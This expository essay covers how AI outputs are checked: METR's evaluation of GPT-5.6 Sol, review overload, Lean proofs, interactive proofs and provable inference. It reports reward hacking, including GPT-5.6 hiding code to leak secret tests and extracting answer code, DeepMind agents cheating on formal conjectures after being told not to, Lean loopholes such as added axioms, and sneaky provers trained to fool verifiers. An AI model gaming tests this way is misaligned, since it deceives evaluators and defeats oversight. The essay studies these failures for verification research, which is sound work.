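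Even perfectly fair tests would cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. A model under pressure to pass can also attack the test. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

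METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts detected cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.

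METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure also depends on METR noticing every exploit, since an unnoticed exploit counts as a success. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Making a test stricter may only help for a while. Takase's *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026) describes a June 2026 paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a coding model improves. A more capable model is better at finding ways to score well without doing the work. The team's remedy is to keep improving the verifier along with the model.

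### When people can't keep up

If neither a program nor another model can determine whether an output is good, people have to check it. At software companies, AI already produces more code than people can read. Programmers there submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before the changes are added to the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double pull requests per engineer. The data covered 196,212 requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median request also grew, from 35 lines of code to 61.

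The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. That could mean that the lost human reviews had been catching little, that the AI tools caught the same faults, or that the damage takes longer to appear. He et al. treat the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the figures do not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the study cannot show exactly how much of the extra output AI caused.

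*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses from reviewers at a large software company. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-written code arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Nearly half said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to. One reviewer described an AI-written repair that fixed the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after accepting the change.

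Reviewers used to read code less closely when it came from a colleague with a good record, but that record is weaker evidence when the colleague may not have read the code. Of the respondents, 49% said programmers were more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said the opposite.

Most respondents who used AI for reviewing thought it made their reviews better and faster. But AI users reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads lead reviewers to use AI.

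Academic publishing has the same imbalance. Martin Monperrus writes that AI can produce a paper in minutes and that each submission takes a reviewer hours. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he calls for automated checking of automated papers. Automated checking works only for the parts of a paper that a program can check, such as whether a calculation gives the stated result.

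The developers in Newman's study favoured making authors do more of the checking before they ask a colleague to review their code. Newman and colleagues recommend, for example, that authors work through an AI review and correct their code before submitting it. Like formal proofs and debates between AI systems, this makes whoever produces an output responsible for showing that it is sound.

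## Machine-checked proofs of AI-written mathematics and code

A proof is a certificate for a theorem, but mathematicians usually leave out steps that a colleague could fill in. Checking such a proof requires an expert and sometimes takes months. A formal proof spells out every step in a language with exact rules, so a program can check it without understanding the subject. The best-known AI-written proofs of 2026 came with formal versions in Lean.

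### How Lean checks a proof

Lean appeared in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Microsoft developed it to verify software, and mathematicians soon adopted it, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts. A user writes definitions or takes them from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, then states the theorem formally and supplies a proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof.

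Take the theorem that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean's definition of addition has two rules, which are n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. The first rule gives the value of n + 0 immediately, but neither rule does the same for 0 + n. This is a complete proof:

```
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus n)
```

The first line states the theorem, and the second proves it for n = 0. "rfl" proves that a thing equals itself, which works here because the first rule turns 0 + 0 into 0. The third line assumes the theorem for n and proves it for n + 1. "Nat.succ" adds one to a number, and "congrArg" applies the same operation to both sides of an equation, so 0 + n = n becomes (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1. By the second rule, the left side is the same as 0 + (n + 1), which completes the proof. If the theorem had been stated as 0 +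 n = n + 1, the second line would have had to prove 0 = 1, and the kernel would have rejected it.

Lean converts these lines into a single expression, the proof term. Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of 7 is "natural number", and the type of a proof term is the statement it proves. The kernel works out the term's type from its parts and compares that type with the theorem. The kernel examines only the finished term, so the check is the same whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote it.

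### Checking time and search time

The kernel checks a proof term part by part, applying a fixed rule to each, so checking time usually grows roughly in proportion to the length of the formal proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released on 20 November 2026 has 17,374,215 lines. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a checker called nanoda checked it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, or about 10,000 lines a second. Another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

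Finding a proof is generally harder than checking one. There are about 10^1,699 texts of 1,000 symbols in an alphabet of 50, and almost none of them are proofs. For ordinary systems of logic, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete when the time allowed is polynomial in n. With no limit on length, the question is undecidable. So no computable formula can give an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof, because a program could then settle the question by checking every text up to that length.

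The rule about checking time fails when a short proof step requires a long computation. Suppose we want to prove that no assignment satisfies a certain 3-SAT formula with 50 variables. The proof can be the single word "decide", which makes the kernel run a procedure that settles the claim. If that procedure tries every assignment, the kernel must check 2^50 of them. A longer proof that derives the result from the clauses may be much faster to check. On a smaller scale, five of the 175,187 files in the Riemann proof reached the limit on computation steps in the lean4lean checker, and passed after Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, raised the limit.

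Until recently, the main obstacle to machine-checking a proof was the labour of writing the formal version. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (John D. Cook, 2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper in which OpenAI claimed to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because Cook counts hours of labour, while OpenAI reports elapsed time and may have run many agents in parallel.

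Anthropic's Claude formalised Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. The formalisation is 13 million lines long, over five times the length of Mathlib, or about 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's paper. The paper relies on decades of earlier work, and Claude also had to formalise the parts of that work that Mathlib lacked.

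Some mathematicians now wait for a formal check before they publish. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge released three results on fluid equations in September and held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished.

### Whether the proof is valid

A passing check is very strong evidence that the proof is valid, but it does not establish that the formal statement matches the claim in the accompanying paper, or that anyone understands the argument.

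Even validity depends on how the author set up the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists several loopholes. An author can declare an extra axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or write "sorry", a placeholder for an unproved step. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a reader should find only the three that Mathlib uses. A command called "native_decide" passes heavy computations to Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel, so a compiler bug could cause Lean to accept a false theorem. AI models do try such tricks. Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 formal conjectures, and 14% cheated after being told not to, according to The Next Web.

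The kernel can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, posted an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1. Kumar's proof did not identify a number that never reaches 1. While examining objections, he found that his method could make Lean accept "False", from which any statement follows. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check on certain nested data types. Kiran Gopinathan, another researcher, reduced the fault to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers released a corrected version the same day.

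Independently written kernels reduce this risk because they are unlikely to share a bug. Sutherland used several to check the Riemann proof. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean each accepted the proof. A rebuild on an isolated machine produced an identical proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. As of 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately, but its check of the complete exported proof was still running.

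The communities behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof on 21 November, one day after its release. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in it. They ran the checkers on an exported copy containing only the proof, because Lean source files can run code during compilation that could interfere with the check. They also said that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system as strong as Lean's logic can prove its own consistency, so proving that a checker for all of that logic never accepts a falsehood requires assumptions beyond it.

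Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. All these programs could have missed a mistake, but that is much less likely than a mistake in a long proof that only a few referees have read.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Someone has to read the formal statement and compare it with the intended theorem. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a statement of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes the work behind that statement. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is a negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on). It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value, because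 every Lean function must return something for every input and Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), reviewers used two independent comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement and not an easier one.

The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* contains a proposal to make this routine. Before anyone attempts an open problem, a short "challenge file" that uses only Mathlib's definitions would specify the exact statement to be proved, and a program called Comparator would test whether a submitted proof matches it. Readers would then have to read a page of definitions instead of millions of lines.

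Checking that a formal theorem means what was intended is harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. A theorem about an algorithm's speed, for example, needs a formal definition of a step, and a careless definition can change what the theorem means. If a single step could multiply or divide numbers of any length, every problem in PSPACE, including 3-SAT, could be solved in polynomial time. A Lean proof that 3-SAT takes polynomial time in that model would be valid, but it would not show that real computers can solve 3-SAT quickly.

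A formal statement may also be weaker than the paper's claim. The Lean version of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, so anyone who wants to use the stronger bound has to check the paper's argument. Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP consists of a paper of about 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to kv.by. The paper also covers a second polynomial, based on round trips through a network, and circuits that only approximate the polynomials. Three independent checkers accepted the Lean proof, but this does not show whether it covers everything in the paper.

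Readers can also misunderstand a correct statement. According to the formal results in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the Navier–Stokes equations have no smooth solution that lasts forever for some smooth starting conditions and some smooth outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* identifies these results as two of the alternatives in the official description of the prize problem. The results do not show how to solve the equations, contrary to early rumours. In a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler writes that some people dispute whether the result settles the problem, because they object to one of its assumptions.

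### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

A paper's proof may differ from the formal proof even if the theorems match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) begins with a simple case. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this fact and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it, although the argument it was meant to verify was wrong.

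Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean version and found two mismatches. One concerns a bound on the first m derivatives of a function, which measure how sharply it changes. The paper claims that controlling m + 4 derivatives of the input is enough, but the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5 because its proof sums a different infinite series. The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, where the Lean proof uses a different method and reaches a different inequality. Neither inequality can obviously replace the other.

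Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the team, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. In that case the theorem is secure, but the paper needs ordinary peer review. This matters most to mathematicians who want to use the paper's intermediate results, such as the bound with m + 4 derivatives, which the Lean proof does not establish.

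The usual procedure encourages differences between the Lean proof and the paper's proof. A model revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and it isn't rewarded for staying close to the paper. If a step in the paper is wrong, Lean will reject a faithful translation, so the model has to find another argument. Translating the Lean proof back into English would produce a readable account, but someone would still have to confirm that it is accurate.

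Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. For example, a text may refer to "the smallest whole-number solution" of an equation, but no algorithm can determine for every equation whether such a solution exists. The result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so specialists can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues did this, and they describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

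### Proofs that nobody yet understands

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet. Alpöge says he has not mastered much of the mathematics the proof uses, and he expects others to simplify it. Rubinstein has published a draft explanation for specialists. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules for the million-dollar prize require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

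Complaints about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper began soon after its release in September. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. Buckmaster calls it "terribly written", though he admits his own rushed papers are not well written either. In a statement, 25 Fields Medal winners criticised the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group on reviewing and sharing results, but said the group would not advise on how fast the company pursues new results.

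The volume of results makes the problem worse. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers, and Strassler writes that there are not enough experts to check and usefully summarize them all. OpenAI also withheld a 1,147-page proof of a result in particle physics while five physicists decided what to do with it. They said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. At a Royal Society meeting on 29 October, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent Lean user, said the companies were doing only one part of the job.

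Some mathematicians think the models can help people understand the proofs. An anonymous early-career researcher quoted by Planet Musings says that ChatGPT explains proofs very well when asked to go through them step by step. Further work may not always require human understanding. Buzzard said of the Fermat formalisation that such AI-written proofs are now robust enough to build on, so later proofs can use their theorems even if nobody has read the original proofs.

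How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what people want from a result. A valid proof of the right statement is enough for them to know that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, but they need to know why the new algorithm works to judge which other problems it might speed up.

### What a verified program guarantees

The same method applies to software. A programmer writes a specification, which serves as the theorem, and a proof that the program meets it on every input. Chip designers use such proofs to confirm their designs work, and French researchers have used formal methods to find errors in software that calculates family benefits, as Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

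Verified software has a good record. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported on their tests of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Using randomly generated programs, they found errors in every compiler they tested, but the errors in CompCert, whose core has a formal proof of correctness, were in unverified parts. Such proofs used to take a lot of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, had taken about 20 person-years, including tool development.

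A machine-checked proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that no entry in the output be larger than the next, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same entries as the input, each the same number of times. Another common mistake is to assume a condition that nothing can satisfy. "If A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a program can pass without doing anything useful. A brief news item, *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, describes a contest in which a team apparently took over the leaderboard this way, though the writer was unsure of the details.

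The proof also has to be about the program that people run. In 2018 developers of Bitcoin's main software found a bug that could have let someone create coins beyond the fixed supply by spending the same input twice. Keagan McClelland, an independent engineer, is now formalising parts of Bitcoin in Lean. In Bitcoin We Trust's *Bitcoin’s 21 Million Limit Doesn’t Enforce Itself* (2026) reports that one assumption in his original model seemed reasonable but did not match the real software's behaviour. In October he compared the model with the software on 100,000 generated tests and found no disagreement, though the tests covered only selected behaviour.

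AI models can write some verified programs, but their success depends heavily on the language. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to automatic solvers, while Lean usually needs more of it written out. The models tested were released before GPT-6 Astra and the versions of Claude that wrote the 2026 proofs, so current models probably do better. *Verina*, another 2025 benchmark, also tested whether models could write the specifications themselves. The best model wrote an adequate one for only about half of the tasks, even though the programs were small.

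### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can guarantee a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out entirely.

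For an insulin pump controlled by AI, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to food, exercise and each dose. The specification might require that the chance of a dangerously low level stay below one in a million per day. A proof would cover every sequence of meals and doses the model allows, including ones that never came up in testing.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI. A proof is about symbols, so what it establishes about the world is only as reliable as the model connecting the two. The body, for example, is too complex to model in the detail needed to prove that a new molecule is harmless, and nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. A proof about a physical device no longer holds if someone tampers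 with the device or a part wears out, so inspectors would have to keep checking the device. Dickson also doubted that AI would make formal verification much more powerful before dangerous systems arrived.

In a 2025 reply to critics, Nora Ammann, who works on guaranteed safe AI, argued that the approach does not need a complete model of the world. A model can include estimates of its own uncertainty and use cautious assumptions, and engineers can begin with systems that do a narrow task. The pump's model could allow for a wide range of responses to insulin, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. However, a model with very wide margins may rule out doses that a patient needs.

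The formal proofs of 2026 weaken Dickson's point about timing, since AI systems now take days to write proofs that people expected to take years, but they do not resolve his objection about models. The insulin model has to come from measurements of patients, so it can be wrong even if every step of the proof is right, whereas the Riemann hypothesis concerns objects that mathematicians have defined exactly. The problem is harder for a general-purpose assistant, because a specification would have to define harm and a world model would have to predict how people respond to the assistant's advice.

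## Interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier tests a strong prover

A Lean proof is a fixed text, and the checker has to go through all of it. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares such certificates to a proof in a book, whose reader cannot ask for clarification. In an interactive proof, the verifier can ask the prover randomly chosen questions. This lets a verifier with little computing power check claims that have no known short certificate, with a small chance of accepting a false claim.

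### Why random questions help

Suppose two diagrams each show 100 computers joined by cables, and a prover claims that no relabelling of the computers turns one network into the other. If the networks were the same, the relabelling would be a certificate, but nobody has found a way to always give a short certificate that they differ. The verifier can instead secretly pick one diagram at random, shuffle its labels at random and ask the prover which diagram it came from. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and will answer correctly in all of 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

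Interactive proofs must meet two conditions. Completeness means an honest prover can get the verifier to accept any true claim. Soundness means no prover, however powerful, can get the verifier to accept a false claim, except with a small stated probability. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. According to lecture notes from MIT, they wanted zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that a claim is true, and realised that traditional written proofs could not be zero-knowledge.

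### The sum-check protocol, step by step

In the sum-check protocol, the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs of 0s and 1s. Suppose the polynomial is g = x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3, with all arithmetic modulo 101 (keeping only the remainder after division by 101). The prover correctly claims that the eight values of g add up to 6, since g is 1 on each of the three inputs with exactly two 1s, 3 when all the variables are 1, and 0 otherwise.

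In round 1, the prover replaces x1 with a variable X and adds up g over the four settings of x2 and x3. The four values are 0, X, X and 2X + 1, so the prover sends 4X + 1. The verifier adds the values at X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 1 + 5 = 6, as claimed. It then picks a random number between 0 and 100, say 10, and sends it to the prover. Since 4 × 10 + 1 = 41, the prover must now show that the four values of g with x1 = 10 add up to 41.

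In round 2, the prover keeps x1 = 10, replaces x2 with X and sums over the two values of x3, which gives 21X + 10. The verifier checks that 10 + 31 = 41 and picks another random number, say 7. The new claim is 21 × 7 + 10 = 157, which is 56 modulo 101.

*Round 3.* Only x3 is left, so the prover sends 17X + 70. The verifier checks that 70 + 87 = 157, which is again 56 modulo 101, and picks 3. At 3, the polynomial equals 121, which is 20 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(10, 7, 3) itself, also gets 20, and accepts.

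The verifier evaluated g once instead of eight times. With 50 variables, it would still evaluate g once, instead of 2^50 times.

Now suppose a dishonest prover claims a total of 7. The honest first message would fail at once, because 1 + 5 is not 7, so the prover has to send a different line. The table shows one attempt, with the same random numbers as before.

| Round | Honest message | Dishonest message | Verifier's check | Random number | Prover's new claim | True value |
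|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4X + 1 | 5X + 1 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 10 | 51 | 41 |
| 2 | 21X + 10 | 31X + 10 | 10 + 41 = 51 | 7 | 25 | 56 |
| 3 | 17X + 70 | 15X + 5 | 5 + 20 = 25 | 3 | 50 | 20 |

Every check within a round succeeds, but the verifier then computes g(10, 7, 3) = 20 instead of 50 and rejects.

The prover could have escaped detection by luck. The lines 5X + 1 and 4X + 1 meet at X = 0, so if the verifier had picked 0 in the first round, the new claim would have been true and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. Because 101 is prime, two different lines agree on at most one of the 101 possible values of X. The chance of this happening is at most 1/101 in each round, so it is at most 3/101, or about 3%, over all three rounds. Katz's *ZK Proofs* shows that, in general, the error is at most the sum of the polynomial's degrees in each variable, divided by the size of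 the number system.

The verifier must also reject any message that is not a line. Otherwise the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals 4X + 1 everywhere except at X = 1, where it equals 6. This polynomial would pass the first check, and the verifier would miss the lie for 100 of the 101 random numbers it could pick.

Repeating the whole protocol five times with new random numbers cuts the chance of error to about one in 43 million. A larger prime has a similar effect without the repetition.

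### Proving that a formula has no solution

*From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (2024) uses the same protocol to prove that a 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable. The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial. The clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" becomes 1 − (1 − x1)x2(1 − x3), which is 0 when the clause is false and 1 when it is true. The product of all the clauses is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so its sum over all assignments is the number of satisfying assignments. The prover claims that this sum is 0.

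In a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses, each clause raises the degree in at most three variables by one, so the degrees add up to at most 600. The prime must be larger than 2^50, so that a positive number of solutions can't leave a remainder of 0 when divided by it. The chance of error is then at most 600/2^50, less than one in a trillion. The verifier reads 50 polynomials with at most 650 coefficients in total. The prover still has to work out the sums, which may mean going through all 2^50 assignments.

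### What IP = PSPACE guarantees

IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan invented the sum-check protocol and used it to give interactive proofs for counting problems. By Toda's theorem, these proofs cover the whole polynomial hierarchy. In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir extended their work to every problem in PSPACE, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023).

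Shamir had to handle long alternations of "there is" and "for every". A "for every" becomes a product of the values at 0 and 1, and each product can double the degree of the polynomial. To keep the messages short enough to read, he first rewrote the statement in a form that keeps the degree low. Alexander Shen later simplified the proof by leaving the statement as it is and adding steps that reduce the degree. Conversely, every problem in IP is in PSPACE, so IP equals PSPACE. This direction holds because a computer can explore all possible conversations one at a time and work out the best any prover could do.

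In principle, someone with a laptop could confirm that a player has a winning strategy in the city-naming game, or that a circuit will never break its rule however long it runs. The guarantee needs no unproved assumption and holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. But an honest prover may need exponential time to answer the questions, and an AI system has to be able to work out who wins the game before it can prove it to anyone.

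### Proofs that a verifier can sample

If a proof of a million lines contains one bad step, someone who reads ten random lines will almost certainly miss it. A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is encoded redundantly, so that any purported proof of a false claim is inconsistent in a large share of places. The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, states that every problem in NP has such proofs of polynomial length. The verifier reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is, and rejects a false claim at least half the time. Twenty repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a million.

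The prover must fix the whole text before learning which bits the verifier will read. Otherwise, it could invent each bit to suit the question. If the text is too long to send, the prover can commit to it with a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. It sends this hash to the verifier. To reveal one of 2^24 entries later, the prover sends the entry and 24 hashes, and the verifier recomputes the hashes from that entry up to the final one.

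To change an entry after the commitment, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash, so soundness now depends on a cryptographic assumption. A proof system that is sound only against provers with limited computing power is called an argument.

### Delegating a computation

Someone who rents a data centre needs a protocol in which proving a result takes little more work than computing it. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published one in 2008. It treats the computation as a circuit arranged in layers, and the prover begins with a claim about the output. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about a random combination of the values one layer down. The two parties repeat this step until they reach a claim about the input, which the verifier can check directly. If the circuit has a regular layout, the verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number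 of layers. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) reports that proving, in this protocol and a later one, takes at most a logarithmic factor more work than the computation.

Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the work in a language model, is particularly easy to check. Multiplying two 5,000 × 5,000 matrices A and B in the standard way takes 125 billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, the verifier picks a random column of numbers r and compares Cr with A(Br), which takes 75 million multiplications. If the verifier works modulo a prime p, it misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/p.

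The Fiat–Shamir method turns a conversation into a document that anyone can check later. The prover computes each "random" question as a hash of all the messages so far. This lets a dishonest prover keep changing its messages in private until it gets convenient questions. With an error of 3/101, that would take about 34 attempts, so practical systems need a far smaller error. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system with an error of 2^-103 per attempt, so a prover that made 2^60 attempts would succeed with probability at most 2^-43.

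Fiat–Shamir requires the assumption that the hash function's outputs behave like random numbers. The sum-check and Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocols, and PCPs whose text is fixed in advance, need no cryptographic assumptions as long as the prover cannot predict the verifier's choices.

### Models that prove their answers

The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. A model can prove this by supplying the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

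Noga Amit and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to give proofs like this along with its answers, and called such networks self-proving models. An accepted proof gives a guarantee about a particular answer, which a model's average accuracy can't do. People write the verifier in advance, and it checks each answer as the model produces it. During training, the model can imitate conversations that the verifier accepted, or receive a reward whenever the verifier accepts one of the model's own conversations.

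A company might also claim that no other model of the same kind would be much more accurate than the one it trained. Measuring a model's error on new examples is easy, but ruling out a better model can take as much data as training one. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), by Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, examines when a prover can help a verifier check such a claim with less data. The verifier needs far fewer examples than a learner for one class of models, but about as many for another. The paper also gives a protocol in which the verifier needs only random examples, though the prover has to request labels for inputs of its choice.

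All these methods need a formal claim to check. A request for a fair summary of a meeting doesn't come with one, such as a polynomial for sum-check or an equation for a self-proving model. One way to handle such requests is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. Another is to train the verifier as well as the prover, without a proof that the verifier is sound.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier against stronger provers on primary-school mathematics problems. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that fooled it. Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

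People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no people took part in the training. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method can therefore make honest work easier to check, but it also produces a model better at misleading people.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies several ways for a trained verifier to question one or more stronger models, and tests the approach on telling two graphs apart and on checking code with language models. Experiments like these measure how well a verifier does against the provers it is tested against, whereas classical soundness covers every possible prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, which people don't do.

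### Proving which model wrote a reply

Customers of an AI service can't tell from a reply whether the provider has substituted a cheaper model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) points out that auditors have a similar problem, because the results of a safety evaluation may not apply if the company has since modified the model. With the methods for delegated computation, a provider can publish a commitment to a model's weights and attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the weights stay secret.

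Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve with academic and industrial partners on 2 November 2026. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one GPU, which takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, needs for the same text.

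Earlier systems were much slower. Anthropic says one of them, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's speed, that would take about nine seconds. Attestable, a company that launched in August, reports 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model but has not published its code. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* says Attestable calls its results alpha.

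Solberg compares his system, Sable, with FlashProve and the 2024 system zkLLM. The times below exclude the initial commitment to the weights.

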